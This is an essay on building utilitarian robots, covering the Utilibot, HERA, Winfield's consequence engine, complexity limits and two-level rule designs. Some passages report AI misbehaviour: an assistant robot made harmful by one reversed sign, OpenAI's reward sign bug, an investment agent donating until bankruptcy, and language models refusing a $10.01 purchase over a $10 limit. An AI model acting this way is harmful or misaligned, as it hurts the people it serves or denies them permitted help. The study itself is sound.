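In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) designed a household robot that would collect its own data. It would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter while guarding against falls, poisoning and burns, which Cloos lists as the three main types of fatal accident at home. The mopping problem is much like the one in the nurse's flat. To decide when to mop, the Utilibot would learn when people usually walk through the kitchen, check the user's calendar and, if still unsure, ask whether the user plans to enter the kitchen within the next twenty minutes.

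The design has four modules. The *user network* estimates the state of the person's health. It starts from a medical questionnaire and then receives heart tracings, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen from a wearable monitor. It is a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. When new evidence arrives, the network updates its estimates. For example, suppose a user with chest pain has a 2% chance of a heart attack, and that 60% of people having one turn pale and sweaty, compared with 3% of those who are not. If the user turns pale and sweaty, the chance becomes:

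(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 29%

The *environment network* records where the bleach and medicines are in the home and how likely an accident is in each place, such as a fall in the kitchen when the floor is wet.

The *decision network* combines these estimates with the robot's possible actions and gives each outcome a utility. Cloos's scale runs from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F (about 42°C) counts as death, and 104°F (40°C) might score −800.

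Cloos says that using vital signs makes the scale less arbitrary, because ideal values are the same for the whole species. That fixes the ends of the scale but not the spacing between them. Suppose a drug will either restore a feverish patient to perfect health or kill them. If the probability of death is *q*, the drug's expected utility is 1,000 − 2,000*q*, which is higher than the fever's −800 whenever *q* is below 0.9. The robot would therefore give the patient a drug with an 89% chance of killing them, to cure a fever that might pass in a few days. The designer could prevent this by counting every later day of life that the patient would lose, or by placing the fever much further from death on the scale.

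The last module, the *planner*, chooses sequences of actions. It treats the problem as a Markov decision process, in which the value of a state includes what is likely to follow from it:

value of state *s* = the highest, over actions *a*, of [reward for *a* in *s* + Σ (probability of next state *s′*) × (value of *s′*)]

Suppose the robot has made tea and can either take it straight to the father or check the stove first. Delivering the tea is worth 5 and checking is worth −1. If the robot doesn't check, there is a 1% chance of a fire worth −1,000, which is an expected value of −10. A robot that considered only the next step would compare 5 with −1 and deliver the tea. The planner values delivering the tea straight away at 5 − 10 = −5 and checking first at −1 + 5 = 4, so it checks the stove. Cloos proposed to solve the whole problem by policy iteration. The program starts with any policy,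 calculates the value of every state under it, switches to a better action wherever it finds one, and repeats until no action changes.

Cloos planned three versions of Utilibot. Utilibot 1.0 would protect the physical health of one user in a laboratory full of sensors. Utilibot 2.0 would measure pleasure and pain as Bentham understood them, allow for faulty sensors, and promote wellbeing by suggesting exercise or reading aloud. Utilibot 3.0 would aim at something close to happiness and take a second person into account. The first version would therefore leave out most of Mill's principle, because it would measure neither happiness in his sense nor the total happiness of a group. Cloos writes that the paper "sketches a potential implementation", and he reports no working robot or experiment.

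### Giving aspirin for a stroke

In a medical emergency, the Utilibot would call for help, give the person a chewable aspirin, supply oxygen through a mask and send their vital signs to the ambulance service. Cloos calls these actions "non-threatening". The main example is a stroke. Cloos writes, citing a 1997 manual, that aspirin greatly reduces the risk of death in this case.

The American Heart Association now advises people not to take aspirin during a suspected stroke. Most strokes come from a blood clot, which aspirin may help, but some come from a burst blood vessel, and aspirin can make the bleeding worse. Only a brain scan can reliably tell the two apart, so doctors usually give aspirin after a scan has ruled out a bleed, within a day or two of the stroke. Someone having a stroke may also be unable to swallow safely. Guidelines no longer recommend oxygen for stroke patients whose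 blood oxygen is normal, so two of the robot's four emergency actions are now out of date.

The following illustrative figures show how the error would affect the robot's choice. The robot has already called an ambulance and estimates an 85% chance of a clot and a 15% chance of a bleed. The utilities are changes on Cloos's scale compared with giving nothing.

| What the robot assumes | Clot (85%) | Bleed (15%) | Expected change from giving aspirin |
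|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin helps in any stroke | +40 | +40 | 34 + 6 = 40 |
| Aspirin helps a clot and worsens a bleed | +40 | −300 | 34 − 45 = −11 |

The robot gives the aspirin under the first assumption and withholds it under the second. With the corrected utilities, aspirin is worth giving only if the chance of a bleed is below 40 ÷ 340, or about 12%. The 40 is probably also too high. In two large trials published in 1997, aspirin given within two days of a clot prevented roughly one death or further stroke for every hundred patients, and waiting an hour or two for a scan loses little of that benefit.

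Better sensors of the kind Cloos proposed would not solve this. The paper notes that a stroke can produce a heart tracing resembling a heart attack. Standard advice for a heart attack is still to call an ambulance and then chew an aspirin, but aspirin may harm someone having a stroke, so a robot that confused the two could give the wrong treatment. Cloos suggested that the robot's database of medicines could be updated online. A designer should update the list of emergency actions in the same way and have a doctor review it.

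### Checking a plan with logic

Jeremy and the Utilibot both look for the best action. A program can instead check whether a moral principle permits an existing plan. In 2017, Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel presented software for this called HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"). It represents several moral principles as logical formulas, so a user can compare what each one permits in the same case.

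Lindner and others later extended the approach from single actions to plans. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) define the utilitarian test for a plan. The designer lists facts that can be true or false and gives each a utility. The value of a state is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in it. A plan is permissible if its final state is at least as good as every state the robot could have reached.

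They illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one other person. The five people's deaths count as −5 and their survival as +5, while the one person's death counts as −1 and survival as +1.

| Plan | Final state | Value | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | Five live, one dies | 5 − 1 = 4 | Yes |
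| Do nothing | Five die, one lives | −5 + 1 = −4 | No |

To find a permissible plan, the program ranks every combination of facts by value, then uses a planner to check whether the robot can reach the best one, then the next best, and so on. The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so twenty facts produce about a million. If the best state the robot can reach does not include the user's goal, the program reports that no permissible plan exists. A robot ordered to mop at nine would therefore have to refuse if leaving the floor alone were even slightly better.

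The advantage of logic is that the program can output the reasons for its judgment. In the trolley case, the reason is that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. Krarup and colleagues tested such explanations in an online survey, using the answers of 245 people. Each participant read a robot's judgment on the trolley problem, with an explanation based on utilitarianism, duty or avoiding harm. They then predicted how the robot would judge pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. People who had read the utilitarian explanation were more likely to expect the robot to approve of pushing. Adding a comparison with the alternative action made no statistically significant difference. The participants had evidently learned something about the robot's principle from a sentence or two, although the two dilemmas are very similar.

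The test fits Mill imperfectly because it counts only the final state. Suppose two exercise routines leave the father equally mobile, but one hurts for ten minutes and the other for an hour. Their final states are the same, so both are permissible, unless the designer adds a fact recording the longer pain. The test also assumes that every action has one known result, so it can't weigh the chance of a clot against the chance of a bleed.

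The action the robot chooses depends on which facts the designer includes. Krarup and colleagues borrow an example from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which Frank, a retired jewel thief, enlists his care robot in a burglary to impress a woman called Jennifer. By the principle Frank follows, the burglary is permissible because impressing her has the highest utility. A utilitarian would at least want to add the victims' happiness. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) makes a related criticism of HERA, that a person has to build its model of causes and effects in advance and the robot can't revise that model when it learns something new.

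### Robots that simulate consequences

Few of these ideas had been implemented in physical robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to give real robots moral principles, one by the Andersons and one at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, where Vanderelst and Winfield worked.

The Bristol robot chose its actions by simulating them. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes its "consequence engine", which simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. According to Winfield (2025), the simulator includes an exact copy of the program that controls the real robot. The engine tries out each possible next action, scores the danger to everyone and passes the results to a layer of logic that can override the robot's normal choice.

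In their introductory example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible moves. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a minor collision and 10 means falling into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. When the human is about to fall, the robot therefore moves ahead and to the right and bumps into them to stop the fall.

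This is consequentialist but not quite utilitarian, because the rule puts the human first instead of adding the scores. Adding them gives the same answer here, since ahead right has the lowest total, 8. But if a collision scored 6 for both the human and the robot, the total would be 12, and a robot that minimised it would let the person fall. Mill counted only sentient creatures, so unless the robot can suffer, it should leave out its own scores and count damage to itself only for what the repairs would cost someone.

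In their experiments, Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One had the consequence engine and the others played the humans. The hole was a virtual square 60 cm wide in an arena of 220 by 180 cm, and a camera system tracked the robots' positions. The simulator needed more computing power than the e-puck had, so it ran on a nearby laptop. It made new predictions every half second and ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each round, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of about 30 actions.

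Alone in the arena, the robot always avoided the hole. With one "human" present, played by another robot, it got close enough in every run to make the human turn away. The researchers then added a second human at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one human about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time, so it saved neither in about 14 runs.

In the run described in detail, the engine favoured neither human, so the robot tried to reach both and was too late to help either. It often succeeded in other runs because of small chance differences in timing. If one human set off slightly earlier, the robot detected the danger to that human first and went to help.

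Under Mill's principle, saving either person is better than saving neither. The problem was in the program, which scored points on the floor by adding together attractions towards the people in danger, and recalculated twice a second. When two attractions are equal, their sum can lead the robot to a spot between the people where it can't help either of them. The program would probably have worked better if it had scored complete rescues, picked one at random in a tie, and stuck to it.

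Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the scenario as a small computer model with a grid of 25 squares, in which each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. They checked it with a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events. They proved that the robot never let someone fall if it had detected that they were in danger and had a safe path to them. They could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The proof is a much stronger result than 33 successful runs, but it holds only for the model, and people on a real floor can stand in many more positions.

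Winfield has argued that consequences are a practical basis for robot ethics because a robot can estimate them by simulation. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* adds that a robot based on duties or virtues is much harder to imagine. This seems doubtful for duties, because in Krarup and colleagues' system the duty-based planner only has to delete forbidden actions from the list, while the utilitarian planner may have to search a vast number of possible states.

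### Changing one line of code

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how much they would have to change to make a helpful robot harmful. They used two 60 cm tall humanoid Nao robots, one playing a human and the other its assistant. One button on the floor carried a reward and another carried a penalty, and only the assistant knew which was which.

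About once a second, the assistant predicted where the human was heading from its direction of movement. It then simulated five options, which were to do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button. The program gave the predicted outcome a score between 0 and 1 for each of them, which rose with their distance from the wrong button. The three experiments differed only in the line that combined the scores:

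```
helpful:      value = score of human
competitive:  value = score of robot
aggressive:   value = −(score of human)
```

The helpful assistant waved and pointed whenever the human approached the wrong button, and otherwise did nothing. The competitive one went straight to the reward, whatever the human did. The aggressive one never tried to win anything for itself. It left the human alone when they were making a mistake, and if they were heading for the right button, it pointed to the wrong one.

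The aggressive version is a serious concern for a utilitarian robot, which needs to know what makes each person in the home happy or miserable. One misplaced minus sign would make the robot use this knowledge to make them miserable. A simple robot with orders not to mop before noon is much safer, since reversing its rule would only make it noisy in the morning. Nallur adds that a typing error could have the same effect as sabotage. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI made roughly this mistake while training a language model on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, and overnight the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which raters had instructions to mark lowest.

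Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server before operating. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires laws. They are probably right about determined attackers, but such a check could still catch accidental errors. A designer could also check a few obvious cases after every change to the code, such as whether the robot still prefers an unbroken hip to a broken one.

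### Planning when moral theories disagree

Some designers may accept Mill's principle but doubt that it is the whole of morality. Others may work for a hospital whose staff disagree about it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that can consult several moral theories at once. The paper criticises the Utilibot's approach for assuming that a single number can express the value of any outcome. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, for example, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which many people would reject.

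Their method comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by imagining how it would look in hindsight from each possible outcome. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues had already applied the method to single decisions in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). They explain it with a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who takes the apple may later feel that they should have tossed the coin, but someone who tosses it and loses has no reason to blame themselves, because the chance was worth taking.

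The planner counts an outcome as a complaint against a policy if another policy could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects at the start. It applies this test for each moral theory and prefers the policy with the lowest total probability of complaints.

The main example is a diabetic called Hal who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some but hasn't given him permission to take it. In the simplest version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so his chance of surviving until it arrives is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. Each death counts as −10.

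| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Wait | 0.84 × −10 = −8.4 |
| Steal | 0.15 × −10 + 0.15 × −10 + 0.1 × −20 = −5 |

If utilitarianism is its only theory, the planner chooses to steal, as a utilitarian would. In that case it must always choose the policy with the highest expected utility, because no complaint can succeed against a policy when no alternative had better prospects. Looking back from the outcomes therefore changes the planner's choice only when the designer adds another theory.

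Kolker and colleagues tested this on a longer version with a delivery in 200 minutes and a chance of arrest. They treated concern for Hal and concern for Carla as separate theories. When the two ranked equally, the planner chose to steal, because Hal was in more danger. When Carla came first, Hal had to stay at home, since no benefit to him could justify any risk to her. Strict priority caused the same problem with the father's pudding and his lost book of poems. Adding an equally ranked rule against theft didn't change the decision to steal but raised the score for complaints from 0.109 to 0.237. When the rule allowed theft with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could and the score fell to 0.147.

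The results are sensible, but the test ignores how much worse one outcome is than another. Missing a slightly better dinner and missing a chance to save a life each count as one complaint, weighted only by probability. A designer who wants to follow Mill should therefore be wary of splitting total happiness into a separate theory for each person, because the size of each gain and loss then matters less.

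The planner also addresses what Kolker and colleagues call a "positive moral loop", a problem that a purely utilitarian robot would face. In their example, a program that manages a company's investments keeps donating to charity until the company is bankrupt. They prevent this with a budget that limits the resources a robot may use for moral reasons before it reaches its goal. A household robot with such a budget could help the neighbours for an hour and still come back to cook dinner. The planner took less than a tenth of a second on the insulin problem, but the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, so Kolker and colleagues recommend it only for small problems.

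### Learning from utilitarian rewards

All of these systems need someone to describe the possible actions and their effects. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this work, because the program learns the effects from experience. To make the program utilitarian, the designer has to base the reward on everyone's happiness.

Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi tried this in 2023 with simple two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. An ordinary agent's reward is its own points, while a utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' points.

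| Agent's move and partner's move | Ordinary reward | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 |

The ordinary agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever its partner does. The utilitarian agent gets a higher reward by cooperating, again whatever its partner does. It learns this by keeping an estimate of each move's value and adjusting it after every round:

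new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discounted value of what follows − old estimate)

If the old estimate for cooperating is 4, the reward is 6 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 4.2, ignoring future rewards. After thousands of rounds, the agent has a policy and can choose an action without adding up anyone's points.

The table also shows that a utilitarian agent will keep cooperating with a partner who always defects, because cooperating produces a total of 4, all of which goes to the partner, while defecting produces a total of 2. This follows from Mill's impartiality, but it could be a mistake in the long run if selfish partners learn that they gain by exploiting others. In 2024 the same researchers studied larger populations in which agents chose their partners. They found that some kinds of moral agent could steer selfish ones towards cooperation, so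 the effect of an agent's morality depends on which other agents it meets.

Tennant and colleagues then applied the method to language models in work presented in 2025. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma model on the prisoner's dilemma, either rewarding it according to the sum of the players' points or penalizing it for defecting against a cooperative partner. The training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of what the model learned carried over to other simple games. In Moor's terms, such a model is closer to an implicit ethical agent than Jeremy is. The designer can read the principle in the reward, but the finished model contains only adjusted weights, and any reasons it gives for cooperating may not be what caused its choice.

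These games leave out the hardest part of the problem, because the points stand for happiness by definition and the program can read them exactly. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark published by Alexander Pan and colleagues in 2023, is closer to ordinary life. It uses 134 text adventure games, with scenes that a language model labelled for several things, including how much the player's choices reduced other characters' wellbeing. The researchers found a tension between scoring points and behaving well, and could reduce the harm by steering the agents. However, the labels are a language model's estimates about fictional people, so an agent trained on them would learn that model's estimates of what makes people unhappy.

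A household robot also can't learn about strokes by giving aspirin to a few hundred patients and observing who dies. It would have to practise in a simulated home, and someone would first have to program what aspirin does to a patient with bleeding in the brain.

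## Deciding when there is no time to calculate

Long before computers existed, critics of utilitarianism objected that people don't have time to work out how each option would affect general happiness before they act. Mill, who reports this objection, thought it was like saying that Christianity cannot guide anyone because there is no time to read the whole Bible before each decision.

Mill answered that people have had plenty of time, "namely, the whole past duration of the human species". They have learned what effects different kinds of action tend to have, and have passed the results down as ordinary moral rules. Someone tempted to steal does not have to work out from scratch whether theft makes people unhappy. Mill compared these rules to the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors don't calculate the almanac on deck, because "they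 go to sea with it ready calculated".

Mill thought philosophers could easily improve many of the rules, and that people still had much to learn about how actions affect happiness. But he rejected ignoring the rules and testing every act by the first principle. He reserved that principle for cases where secondary principles conflict.

Navigators needed about four hours to calculate a ship's longitude from the position of the moon before the first Nautical Almanac, for 1767, and still needed about half an hour with it. A robot with stored rules also has some work left to do, because it must recognise the situation it is in. The analogy is weaker for rules about how robots themselves should behave, because people have thousands of years' experience of gossiping neighbours but little of ten thousand identical robots that each know a family's secrets.

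### How many futures are there?

Suppose the household robot can choose among ten actions every minute and looks ten minutes ahead. It has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible sequences of actions. If each action can turn out in two ways, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible histories. A computer that checked a million histories per second would need about four months to plan those ten minutes.

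Treating the problem as a Markov decision process saves much of this effort, because many histories lead to the same state and the planner values each state only once per step. With 1,000 states, the same problem takes about 200,000 calculations. But the number of states still doubles with every fact the robot tracks, and sixty facts give more than a quintillion states.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces the difficulty with a salad bar. Pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious but revolting together, so finding the best salad means considering every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years at one per second. At a billion per second, fifty ingredients would take 13 days and sixty about 37 years. (The paper says 37 billion years, which must be a slip.)

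Actions combine in the same way. If a robot can do each of four actions at most once, it has 15 possible plans, or 64 if the order matters. With ten actions, it has 1,023 plans, or 9,864,100 if the order matters.

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. Stenseke collects results for the main tasks of a consequentialist machine, and most are intractable:

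| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Work out exact probabilities in an unrestricted Bayesian network | NP-hard |
| Work them out approximately | NP-hard |
| Plan a limited number of steps without seeing the whole state | PSPACE-complete |
| Plan without a time limit and without seeing the whole state | Undecidable |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it. The Utilibot's design relied on a Bayesian network and a planner, so these results apply to it directly.

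Stenseke also reports that Felix Lindner and colleagues compared how hard it is to check a plan against different moral principles. Checking whether a plan contains a forbidden action takes time proportional to the plan's length, while checking whether it is permissible on utilitarian grounds is PSPACE-complete. The utilitarian check is harder because, as Krarup and colleagues define it, it involves every state the robot could have reached.

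### What "intractable" means for a robot

These results describe how fast the work grows in the worst case, so a particular household problem may still be easy. If causes form a chain in which each event depends only on the one before, a program can calculate the probabilities quickly. The salad result assumes that any combination may have unexpected effects, but mopping the floor and reading aloud to the father hardly affect each other. When the effects of actions simply add up, the robot can choose each action separately.

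Intractability rules out a guarantee that the robot will always find the best action in reasonable time. For NP-hard problems, this depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved by early December 2026. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". That is probably true, but imperfection alone is no reason to reject the robot, since hospitals employ nurses who are also imperfect. The results also do not refute Mill's principle as a criterion of rightness.

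Rules may also take a lot of computation to follow. Stenseke points out that "do not harm others" is fairly simple for a self-driving car, for which it mostly means avoiding collisions, but that a robot in a classroom could cause harm in endless ways. A robot can look up the right action in a table in one step, but someone must first fill in the table.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe what a machine gives up when its computing power is limited. *Breadth* is the number of individuals and relationships that it represents separately, and *depth* is the number of steps it looks ahead. In their simplest model:

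cost = α × breadth + β × breadth × depth^*p*

Here α, β and *p* are constants, and *p* is at least 1. Suppose all three equal 1 and the robot can do at most 60 units of computation. If it represents the nurse, her father and their relationship, its breadth is 3 and it can look 19 steps ahead. If it adds the cat, the neighbour downstairs and every relationship among the four, its breadth is 10 and it can look only 5 steps ahead.

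Their worked example is a small online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Polarisation and disagreement count as negative.

| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

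A program that looks two steps ahead sanctions all three people, because it misses the later backlash. A program that represents the three as a single group makes the same mistake however far ahead it looks, because it has to treat them alike. The example assumes the program knows exactly how people will react, so a real moderator would probably do worse.

This is awkward for a utilitarian robot because Mill wanted to count everyone an action affects, and each extra person the robot considers reduces how far ahead it can predict what will happen to all of them.

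### Designs that save time

The simplest remedy is to look fewer steps ahead. Looking three steps ahead instead of ten reduces the number of sequences from ten billion to a thousand. Chess programs stop early and estimate how good the resulting position is. A household robot needs a similar estimate, or it will ignore a stove that will start a fire on the fourth step.

The robot can also simulate some futures at random and average the results. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so a result ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many simulations. This method handles rare disasters badly. Suppose the father has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling if the robot mops at two. In 100 simulated afternoons, the robot will see no fall about 90% of the time and treat the risk as zero. Otherwise, it will overestimate the risk at least tenfold. A designer should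 make the robot simulate a fall deliberately and multiply the harm by the true probability of a fall.

A third design computes the policy in advance. The manufacturer can compute for a month to settle a choice that the robot then makes in milliseconds. But a policy covers only the states its designers modelled, and it goes out of date, as the Utilibot's advice on aspirin did. Eggleston observes that if moral rules are like an almanac, people should correct them when the data turn out to be wrong. Learning the policy from experience still requires computation, which happens during training.

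Rules take less space than a full policy, since one rule covers many states. The designer can add triggers that make the robot calculate instead of following a rule. Mill's trigger is a conflict between rules. Others could be very high stakes, or a situation unlike any the designer considered. The robot has to check the triggers quickly, or it will run out of time before it decides whether to calculate.

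The philosopher R. M. Hare gave this arrangement its best-known form in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the *critical* level, an ideal thinker with unlimited time and knowledge, whom Hare called the archangel, judges actions as an act utilitarian would. At the *intuitive* level, people with limited time follow the rules they have learned. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* applies this to machines, proposing that a machine start with W. D. Ross's list of ordinary duties and rely more on calculation as its information improves.

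Hare's critical level both selects the rules and settles conflicts between them. Selecting rules is probably the more valuable function for a robot, because its manufacturer can do it overnight on large computers.

### A reminder and a promise

A two-level robot could work as follows, writing EH for expected happiness as before:

```
act_now(situation, deadline):
    allowed = options that break no rule
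    if allowed is not empty and no trigger applies:
        return the allowed option that the stored policy ranks first
    while there is time before the deadline:
        improve the estimate of EH for every option
    if the best option leads by more than the likely error:
        return that option
    return the default for this kind of conflict

review_overnight(record):
    for each case in which the robot calculated:
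        estimate EH again, with more time and data
        propose a change to the rules or defaults
    a person approves or rejects each change
```

Suppose the nurse's father has to take a new heart tablet at noon. He hasn't told his daughter about it, because she worries, and the robot has promised to keep it private. The robot's rules require it to remind him when a dose is due, keep its promises, and tell a carer if a late dose becomes dangerous.

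At noon he is sitting at the table with his daughter. Speaking aloud would break the promise, and waiting would break the rule about reminders. Making his watch vibrate breaks neither, so the robot does that without calculating anything.

By three o'clock the father has ignored every reminder. The delay is becoming dangerous, so the robot can no longer obey both the promise and the rule about telling a carer. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an emergency that would reduce happiness by 300 units. Telling his daughter would reduce that chance to 1%, but it would lower the father's happiness by 6 units and other patients' by 2, because they would trust their robots less.

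| Option | Emergency | Broken promise | Expected happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reminding him | 0.05 × −300 = −15 | 0 | −15 |
| Tell his daughter | 0.01 × −300 = −3 | −8 | −11 |

The robot tells the daughter if it trusts its estimate of the risk. If the true chance could be anywhere between 1% and 5%, either option might be better, so the robot uses its default. A sensible default is to warn the father that it will tell his daughter at four unless he takes the tablet.

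The manufacturer's computers can work out overnight how likely an emergency must be before the robot should break its promise. If telling a carer always removes four fifths of the risk, and *p* is the chance of an emergency, the robot should break the promise when 0.8 × *p* × 300 is more than 8, or when *p* is above 1 in 30. That threshold can become a new rule, so the robot won't need to calculate next time. The manufacturer should also change the promise so that the robot explains at the start that confidentiality has limits, as doctors often do with patients, and won't have to break its word.

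EthEl, the Andersons' reminder robot, faces a similar choice in Comstock's account. After the first hour's delay, it gives reminders every five minutes for two more hours and then must decide whether to notify an overseer. None of its three scores covers a promise. The Andersons' program also inferred a rule for challenging a patient's refusal from experts' verdicts on a few cases. The refusal must be less than fully autonomous, and accepting it must either cause some harm or seriously reduce the patient's benefit. Under this rule, the robot would need to find out whether the father is confused or just stubborn, which the table above leaves out.

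### When should a rule yield?

J. J. C. Smart's charge of "rule-worship" applies to a robot that obeys a rule when it knows that breaking the rule would do more good. Mill would probably have agreed with Smart. Eggleston lists many passages in which Mill allows exceptions to rules, including one from the 1837 review he wrote with Grote. Eggleston also finds evidence that Mill objected to following a rule when breaking it would better serve the rule's own purpose.

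But a robot can usually only estimate whether breaking a rule would do more good, and the rule is evidence that the estimate may be wrong. The robot can combine the estimate and the rule using the formula for correcting a noisy sensor. Suppose that breaking a promise of a certain kind usually lowers happiness by 10 units, but the robot calculates that breaking this one would raise it by 12. If the right weight *k* for its calculations is 0.5, the best estimate is −10 + 0.5 × 22 = 1, and it should break the promise. If the right weight is only 0.25, the best estimate is −4.5, and it should keep the promise.

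The weight should be lower when the robot has searched through many possible exceptions, because it has probably overestimated the benefits of the one with the highest score. Mill acknowledged that people tempted to break a rule will find reasons to do so, though he thought this was true under every moral system. A robot has no temptations of its own, but its owner may be tempted and may invent convincing reasons for the robot to break a rule.

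Cases that a rule's author did not foresee are harder. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, discuss a well-known example from legal philosophy in which a rule bans vehicles from a park to protect pedestrians, but an ambulance needs to enter to collect an injured person. They conclude that the driver should break the rule, and that a machine should give rules less weight in novel situations.

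Mill's trigger would work here if the robot driving the ambulance also had a rule about helping injured people, because that rule would conflict with the traffic rules. If it had only traffic rules, it would stop at the gate and detect no problem. A designer should therefore include a few very general rules, such as one to prevent serious injury, partly so that they conflict with badly written specific ones.

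Novel situations also make calculation less reliable. Szabo and Modgil imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It has time to save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of scarce insulin in another. With little time to think, FROBO predicts that the blockade will last, calculates that the insulin will save more people, and leaves the patient to die. A longer analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon. A simple rule to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger would have saved the patient.

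This example supports the rule less than it seems to. FROBO's mistake was partly to treat its prediction as certain. If the insulin would keep 24 people alive during a long blockade, saving it gives the higher expected number of survivors whenever the chance of a long blockade is above 1 in 24. Even if the blockade will "probably" end soon, the chance of a long one may easily be higher than that. The rule is better only if FROBO's estimates are too poor to show that the chance is above 1 in 24, or if the hospital can get insulin elsewhere.

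Szabo and Modgil propose reducing a moral theory's weight for any action it can't evaluate reliably. They prove that this can make a machine choose one action over another that every theory ranks higher. They defend the result as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups of data reverses a trend found in each group. For a robot that follows only Mill's principle, it seems simpler to keep the theory's full weight and use more cautious probabilities.

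### Written rules for today's robots

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A robot controlled by a language model can accept rules written in English, so it is now practical to give it secondary principles like Mill's.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which reports the roboticists' remark, describes a way to write such rules automatically. Researchers at Google DeepMind used AI models to generate undesirable situations from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports. The models then summarised how a robot should respond in a list of rules, called a constitution. A model then generated hypothetical cases in which a rule would give the wrong answer and amended the rule, which tended to make it more general. The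 best generated constitution agreed with human judgments on 84.3% of the test questions and did better than constitutions written by people.

This process resembles Mill's account of how morality develops, since the rules come from experience of what hurts people and remain open to improvement. It is also much faster than waiting for humanity to learn from its mistakes. However, the robot still has to recognise exceptions to the resulting rules. Szabo and Modgil describe a rescue robot that obeys Asimov's ban on letting humans come to harm, and so interrupts someone cutting open a victim's windpipe to help the victim breathe.

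Language models tend to apply rules too literally. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo et al., 2025) compared models' decisions with people's when following a policy gave a poor result. For example, most people with a $10 limit would still buy flour for $10.01, but most models refused. Asking the models to apply an ethical framework did not solve the problem. Training them on people's explanations of their decisions worked much better, even for situations unlike those in the training data. OpenAI's models needed only 50 examples with explanations.

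*From Literal to Liberal* (2025) tries to get a similar improvement without training, by giving the model instructions for reasoning about a rule's purpose. This would be cheaper for a robot maker, who could change the instructions whenever a rule caused trouble. But a model that is good at finding exceptions may also be easier for an owner to talk into making one.

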